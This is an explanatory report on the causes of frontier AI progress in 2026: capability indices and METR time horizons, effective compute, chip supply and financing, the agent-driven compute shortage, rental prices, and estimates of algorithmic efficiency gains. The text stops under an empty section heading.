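# What drives frontier AI progress in 2026: computing power, data, algorithms and the race between the United States and China

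## How is progress at the AI frontier measured and divided into causes?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading ones in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, which is usually attributed to computing power (compute), data and algorithms. Estimating how much each contributed requires a measure of capability and a method for dividing the improvement among the three causes. Researchers have both, but the results depend on the assumptions behind them.

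### How a frontier model is made

Training starts with a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) and a very large body of text and other data. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of each document, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly more accurate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence produced by this simple process.

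Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. A task packaged with its grader is called an RL environment. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or carry out a long task, is called inference.

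A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Developers also use compute for trial runs, known as experiment compute, and for inference. The unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak operations per second of one Nvidia H100 chip. Data includes pre-training text, example answers, RL environments and material written by other models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Algorithms include the network's design, the training procedure and the ratio of model size to data.

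### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, every good model scores near the top, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A single benchmark therefore cannot measure all the progress from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026.

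The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining results from many tests. As of June 2026, Epoch AI used 41 tests and worked out their relative difficulty from the models that had been run on more than one. Suppose models A and B were both run on an easy test, and B and C were both run on a hard one. B's two results link the tests, so A and C can be placed on one scale even though they were never run on the same test. For each test, Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score.

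The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The fit determines every other model's score.

The best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These rates come from lines Epoch AI drew through the models that held the record on their release day: 13 reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and 10 non-reasoning models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Fourteen points is 70 percent of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

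Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter. The trend line fitted to models released up to June gives 168 for that date, with a 90 percent prediction range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range. A single score like this is weak evidence that the trend has become steeper and no evidence that it has slowed.

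Single scores are also fairly imprecise. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159 to 166, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 both score within a point of that, so the three are effectively tied. The index is better for measuring a trend over two years than for identifying which company leads in a given month.

Interpreting a point on the index is a harder problem. Epoch AI calls an ECI value, taken alone, "an abstract number". Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines which steps on the index count as equal. If the scale were stretched at its upper end, the line would steepen with no change in the real pace, so "14 against 6" is poor support for the claim that progress more than doubled in speed.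 Lewis adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they test, so the acceleration of 2024 could be an artifact of measurement. This has not been demonstrated, but the possibility is a reason to seek a measure whose units mean something outside the tests.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the present procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times.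 The model then attempts every task six times. A logistic curve ties the two together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives examples of such tasks. A task of a few seconds is picking out which of several files probably holds a password. A task of some minutes is writing a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table. One of the longest tasks, at around eight hours, is repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words someone has scrambled.

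A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the model can work unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Models also fail some tasks shorter than their horizon and complete some longer ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

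In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

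METR needed those new tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, too few failures remain to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon therefore saturates, just like the benchmarks it was meant to improve on.

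ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the newest tasks have the same weakness, the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis does not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well.

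Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between roughly 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours and minutes have an everyday meaning, but equal ratios of them, like equal differences in index points, don't represent equal steps in capability.

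The most serious objection concerns the choice of tasks. METR built its suite from problems whose solutions a program can check. Rein gave the practical reasons that such tests are cheap to run and that METR sees the gravest risks in software and AI research. This choice biases the measure, because reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, so the tasks come from the kind of work on which models are likely to improve fastest. METR's researchers have listed automatic scoring among the ways their tasks differ from real ones, since it leaves less room for open-endedness and value judgments. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* turns that passage into a broad attack on the measure, but goes too far in arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the results.

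Results on less tidy work support the same conclusion. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and in one of them models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers the company's own research, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A horizon of 27 hours would suggest a completion rate well above half. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ, but using the horizon to forecast office work would greatly overestimate what agents can do. Agents are also improving at less tidy work, though from a lower level, and OpenAI's estimate doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent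 in October.

Neither the index nor the horizon separates pre-training from post-training. Perplexity, which Pachocki proposes as a shared measure, partly does, because it measures how badly a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen and leaves out whatever post-training adds. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's published perplexity figures, measured on text from its own codebase, have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

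### Effective compute and the division of credit

Attempts to divide progress into causes begin with a regularity: for a given recipe, more training compute yields a more capable model. Plotted with compute on a logarithmic axis, the relation is roughly a rising line. Better algorithms or better data move that line to the left, so that a developer reaches the same capability with less compute. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute that a fixed capability requires. The accumulated saving since some reference date is the compute efficiency gain, and an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI gives the standard definition built on it:

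effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms. Log 4 / log 12 is about 0.56, so compute accounts for about 56 percent of the growth and software efficiency for about 44 percent.

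These numbers are rounded to simplify the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Most estimates of the efficiency gain are around several times a year, with very large margins of error.

The split in the illustration is clean because it assumes that each factor would have grown just as fast without the other. But some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the year's new algorithm is worth a factor of 3 at this year's compute but would have been worth only 1.5 at last year's. Extra compute alone would have multiplied effective compute by 4, and the new algorithm alone by 1.5, which together make 6, but actual growth was a factor of 12. The remaining factor of 2, about 28 percent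 of the growth in logarithms, exists only because both changes happened together. An analyst can correctly credit software with a factor of 3 by comparing the old and new algorithms at this year's compute, or with 1.5 by asking what would have happened had compute stood still.

The causes are also hard to separate in other ways. Software progress depends partly on compute for experiments, because new algorithms need testing and many that look good in small trials fail in large ones. The value of an algorithm can also depend on model size. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and became valuable once more compute had made models large enough.

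Distillation also makes it harder to attribute progress to its causes. Analysts usually count only the compute that trained the smaller model and leave out the compute used for the larger model that supplied the data. This makes the larger model's compute look like an efficiency gain in the smaller one. Copying a stronger model makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but does not produce a higher one.

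The definition also doesn't cover inference. A reasoning model can score higher by spending longer on each answer, with no change in its training compute, and an analyst who looks only at training will attribute the improvement to better software. The division into causes also can't be more accurate than the capability measure it relies on. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks, that tuning is part of the reason the models reach the same score with less compute.

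## How much computing power do the leading developers have, and why is it short?

Training compute is easier to measure than software efficiency, the other factor in effective compute. Training requires chips, buildings and electricity, which Epoch AI can track through building permits and satellite images.

### Growth in training runs, chips and budgets

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Together these give 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute. In logarithms, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more money and one quarter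 from better chips, though this split is rough because the periods do not match exactly and chips are only part of the cost. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation became the majority of new purchases.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is slower than the growth of the largest training runs. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. The stock can't keep growing faster than sales, so its growth must slow towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth picks up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth of 2.6-fold for the latest year it measured, so most of that slowdown has already happened.

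The quantities of computing power are still very large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI believes OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

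### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five best-supplied American developers was using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
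| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so tripling the power quadrupled the compute. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because they depend on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips.

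The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world total depends on the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, which would put the five developers' share at 38 percent. If the delay is two quarters, the estimate falls to 12 million and the share rises to 51 percent. The essay, written before the newer estimates, put the share at "probably less than half".

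Much of the remaining computing power is used for things other than frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Google's own Gemini models to companies. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. Smaller developers, people running open models, and models for video, biology and robotics probably account for most of the rest, though nobody has a full breakdown.

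OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Several of them rent chips to the leading AI developers while building competing models.

A leading developer can grow faster than chip production for some years by outbidding other users, because so many chips do other work. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Fourfold annual growth would then require investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every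 year. That investment could be about $1 trillion in 2027.

Only a small part of a developer's compute goes into the training run that produces a released model. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, which includes training, and the other half for inference. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, but final training runs used only a minority of it. Epoch AI found the same at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending before going public. The rest of the research and development compute went to experiments, basic research and producing synthetic data. If OpenAI kept to that pattern in 2025, its final training runs used less than a quarter of its compute.

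The fivefold growth rate therefore applies to a minority of the computing power developers buy. For a while, a company can expand its largest training run faster than its total supply of chips by taking chips from experiments or from serving customers. In a shortage, though, it also has strong reasons to keep those chips where they are.

### The overhang and the investment loop

Chip factories take years to build, yet the stock of AI chips has more than tripled annually. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, argues that this was possible because AI drew on an overhang, meaning capacity that other industries had already built and that AI companies could quickly take over. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were producing close to 100 million graphics processing units (GPUs) a year, mostly for video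 games. The arithmetic behind game graphics also suits neural networks, and chip factories can switch to a new design fairly easily. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had already moved to computers, where software could take part in it. Newman compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread within a few years because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

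Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, but that figure is too high. Doubling every seven months, the rate he also gives, yields a factor of about 170 from January 2022 to May 2026. The larger figure may reflect data that begin in 2022 and leave out older chips, which makes the starting stock look smaller than it was.

The argument still holds after the correction, but AI can take over existing chip production capacity only once. Newman reports that AI is commonly expected to use most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030, and cites an analyst's forecast that it will take 69 percent of all memory production in 2027. After that point, making more AI chips requires more factories. The slowdown in new computing capacity since 2023 fits this account, although 2023 was an unusual year because companies rushed to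 buy chips after ChatGPT's success.

The overhang did not cover every component equally. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than by the processors themselves. Ordinary gaming chips use neither HBM nor this kind of packaging, so there was much less existing capacity to take over.

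Newman's other explanation is a feedback loop in which the leading companies' success attracts investment, customers and staff, which bring more success. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts compute at the center of this loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute used to make even better models. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. These totals are somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens that customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, but this affects the totals much more than their growth.

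Current revenue could not have paid for the expansion, so lenders advanced money against future revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the program was financed with nearly $50 billion in debt. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Because Broadcom profits from each machine sold, it agreed to cover much of the shortfall on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. A similar arrangement, guaranteed by Google, raised another $15.2 billion for five data centers.

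Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last. Still, investors lent billions based on little more than Anthropic's prospects, and Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

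That conclusion is sound for borrowers backed by a company like Google or Broadcom, but weaker for the rest of the industry. A loop funded by borrowing depends on revenue continuing to grow fast enough to service the debt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, investors sold AI shares heavily in October, and shares of the smaller cloud companies that had borrowed to buy GPUs fell furthest.

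Newman expected the loop to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. He called Google the most surprising failure among their competitors, though he said it would be unwise to count the company out. His assessment of Google was soon out of date. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index, and in November it ranked the more widely available Gemini 4 Neon third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google also owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a company with that much compute can catch up without first leading in revenue.

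### Why agents need so much capacity

The shortage of 2026, which many writers call the compute crunch, began with the growing use of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A question to a chatbot may need a few thousand tokens, the chunks of a few letters in which language models read and write text. An agent can work for hours, and programmers often run several at once. Newman estimates that a software engineer can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

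Traffic through OpenAI's developer API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token use is growing roughly tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold.

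The two rates are not strictly comparable. Token counts combine large models with small ones that use much less computing power, and many of Google's tokens are summaries of search results. Models also need less computing power to run each year, which lets the same chips serve more users but also creates new demand. The gap between the rates is wide enough that these factors probably don't explain all of it, but the ratio of three to one is only approximate.

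Agents are demanding because of the length of their context, the text that a model must take into account. Epoch AI calculates the time that each stage of inference takes as

time = max(time to calculate, time to move data)

When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, and its speed is limited by how fast the chips can calculate. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch from memory the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and a cache of results from processing the conversation so far. When the chips handle several users' requests together, one fetch of the weights serves them all, but each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

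Epoch AI uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as its example. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A conversation of 8,500 tokens has a cache of about 0.28 gigabytes, so about 1,800 such conversations add as much data traffic as the weights. At 128,000 tokens each, about 120 conversations are enough.

At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips could have generated around 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. This is partly because longer prompts need larger caches and partly because they take more computation to process. Epoch AI's estimates of potential demand from programmers ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The same supply of chips could therefore be ample for ordinary chat but far too small for agents.

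### The Inference Performance Index

The H100e counts only peak operations and ignores memory. Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to correct for this. *Is a compute crunch coming?* had treated each request as a single exchange with a fresh prompt, but an agent returns to the same long context repeatedly, so most of it is normally already in the cache. The new index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on operations per second, the amount and speed of memory, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic.

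According to a Russian-language summary of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra line, has eight times the agent-serving capacity of an H200, from the previous generation, although its advantage in peak compute is much smaller. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the total agent-serving capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 (90 percent interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while peak compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the agent-serving capacity but only half of the peak compute.

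H100e figures therefore greatly understate how fast the supply available to agents has grown. The shortage persisted anyway, which suggests that demand grew even faster. The index, however, describes what the hardware could do and leaves out the quality of the software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. The growth rate is unaffected if software falls short by a similar proportion every year, but if software for new chips starts out poor and improves later, the true increase in the year to mid-2026 was smaller than 4.6-fold.

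Epoch AI expects growth in agent-serving capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. Nvidia's next upgrade, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, should increase capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the move from the H200 to the GB300.

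The number of agents the chips can support also depends heavily on which models the agents use. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

### What limits supply

Memory was the first limit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by spring 2026 all three had sold most of that year's supply. HBM now accounts for 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. The shortage is expected to last at least three more years, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. In March Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces how much memory models need, and shares in the memory makers fell briefly. Using less memory per request does not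 necessarily reduce total demand, since cheaper requests lead to more use.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's cutting-edge chips, and its most advanced factories were already running at full capacity in the spring. A new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest about $55 billion in 2026, a third more than the year before, but its investment has fallen from around half of its sales in 2022 to about a third. AI agents have also strained the supply of ordinary central processors (CPUs), which coordinate the agents' work. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every twelve in chatbot systems.

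The Economist traces the shortage to an imbalance in investment. The five hyperscalers have tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment increased theirs by only half over the same period. These suppliers have reason to be cautious. A factory ordered in 2026 will not open until 2028 or later and must then earn money for many years. If demand falls in the meantime, its owner bears the loss.

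The last constraint is power and buildings. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI puts its up-front cost at $38 billion. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in the spring that customers had already reserved all the power available through 2026. By one count, local protests and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025. Some of what companies spend in a given year therefore buys no computing power that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that the hyperscalers' budgets include leases and power contracts for future sites as well as the upkeep of existing ones.

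Observers disagree about what limits computing power most. Kardwell named power, construction and hardware delivery times together. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were too few chips to fill the data centers already under construction. That would make chips the tighter limit, at least in the spring of 2026. The main limit probably varies by location, since chips can go to any site with power but a power connection cannot move. If chips are the tighter limit overall, approving more data centers would do little to relieve the shortage in the short run.

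### Prices, rationing and disputes

Rental prices are the best public evidence of scarcity, because customers pay them. The rent for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, had been falling as better chips arrived, but it began to rise towards the end of 2025. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026, in Russian) cites figures from the data company Silicon Data, which show that an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price on one-year contracts had risen 60 percent in the year to October. Data from another firm, Ornn, show a 35 percent increase between January and October.

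These sources measure different things, and even the price level is uncertain. In mid-October an index of completed transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But prices rise in all the series, and four-year-old chips very rarely become more expensive.

The same Ornn data, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published, show that rents for the H200 rose 160 percent between January and October, more than four times as much as for the H100. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. A general shortage of computing power would have raised both prices by similar proportions, so the difference suggests that customers were mainly short of memory, as one would expect if agents were driving demand.

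Companies also rationed access. From March, Anthropic limited the use of its tools at busy times, and its service suffered frequent outages. The interface businesses use to access Claude was down for almost 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8, which is 98.95 percent availability. Established cloud providers aim for 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. In April, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming agent. Cloud companies began to demand multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30 percent of the price paid in advance. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was shelving projects for lack of compute.

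Anthropic's own planning, as well as the worldwide shortage, contributed to its troubles. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer Tae Kim argues that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow, while OpenAI had ordered aggressively. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticized rivals in December 2025 for taking too much risk, and said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. A company that orders too little can normally buy more at short notice, but in 2026 the shortage made that expensive.

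Anthropic's subsequent search for capacity supports this. In May it agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, the parent of a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. It also approached Meta, which decided against supplying chips for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Colossus 1, the main data center in the SpaceX deal, held about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX had that capacity to spare because its own models had found few users, so the shortage, though severe for some developers, did not affect all of them.

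Even Google, the best-supplied company, has had to choose between its own projects. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that researchers there were fiercely divided over how to allocate compute. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, sometimes overrode the formal process to favor projects he considered important. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little went to long-term research. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after telling a team that the company had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. The report relies on unnamed sources for much of this. But it fits the way developers divide their compute, because every chip that serves customers or a final training run is unavailable for experiments.

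### Altman's warning about double counting

In November 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that chipmakers might be planning for more demand than exists. As Fakti.bg summarizes his argument, several manufacturers are each expanding because they assume that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will buy huge volumes from them. If three suppliers each plan for most of the same customer's budget, their combined plans exceed what that customer can afford or can install in the available data centers. Altman accepted that supply was still behind demand in the short run. Earlier in the year he had urged TSMC to build more capacity. The two positions are compatible because factories begun in 2026 will serve demand from 2028 onward.

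Altman is also a very large customer, and he may get better terms if chipmakers worry about selling their output. But independent reporting by The Wall Street Journal supports his point. It reported that some companies were contracting for more capacity than they needed in case they could not get enough, and that some startups had overestimated demand for their products and had to resell the excess. Buyers in any shortage have a reason to order too much, and they can cancel or resell once deliveries improve.

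This makes order books poor evidence of future demand. Micron has contracted more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, has filled nearly all of its capacity for that year. Both figures could count some data centers twice or include data centers that nobody will build. Nick Frosst, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says suppliers have canceled many announced projects or built them much smaller than promised.

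Hoarding can also raise rents, because a chip one company holds in reserve is unavailable to others. But it cannot easily explain outages, usage limits or the closing of a product, which come from real use. The 2026 shortage was therefore real, though whether it will last into 2028 is much less certain. Rental prices at the end of November gave no clear sign of reversing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports further weekly increases for the H100, H200 and B200, and a fall for the newer B300.

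## How fast do algorithms improve, and what do the estimates measure?

Researchers can track growth in computing power through chip sales, building permits and rental prices. Software progress, the other factor in effective compute, has no such records, so they infer it from released models or small experiments.

### Two ways of estimating the rate

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher kept only the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm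 of their compute over time. The slope is the rate of progress at that level.

The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and 57-fold by a weighted average. The estimates varied enormously between scores. The yearly fall was twofold at a score of 50, based on two models released five weeks apart, and 30,000-fold at a score of 45.

Comparing two models released close together can produce extreme estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the whole saving came from a month of algorithmic progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²) a year. xAI more likely used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient software.

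The choice of performance level mattered in older work too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 percent.

The other method fits a statistical model of compute, capability and time to many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

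C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

Compute and software have improved together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models not produced by distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

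That sixfold rate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold rate, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a 20-fold rate. When k is small, extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the formula assigns more of it to software. The researchers had no good explanation for Llama 3.1's low value and suspected it was unreliable, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

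### The main estimates

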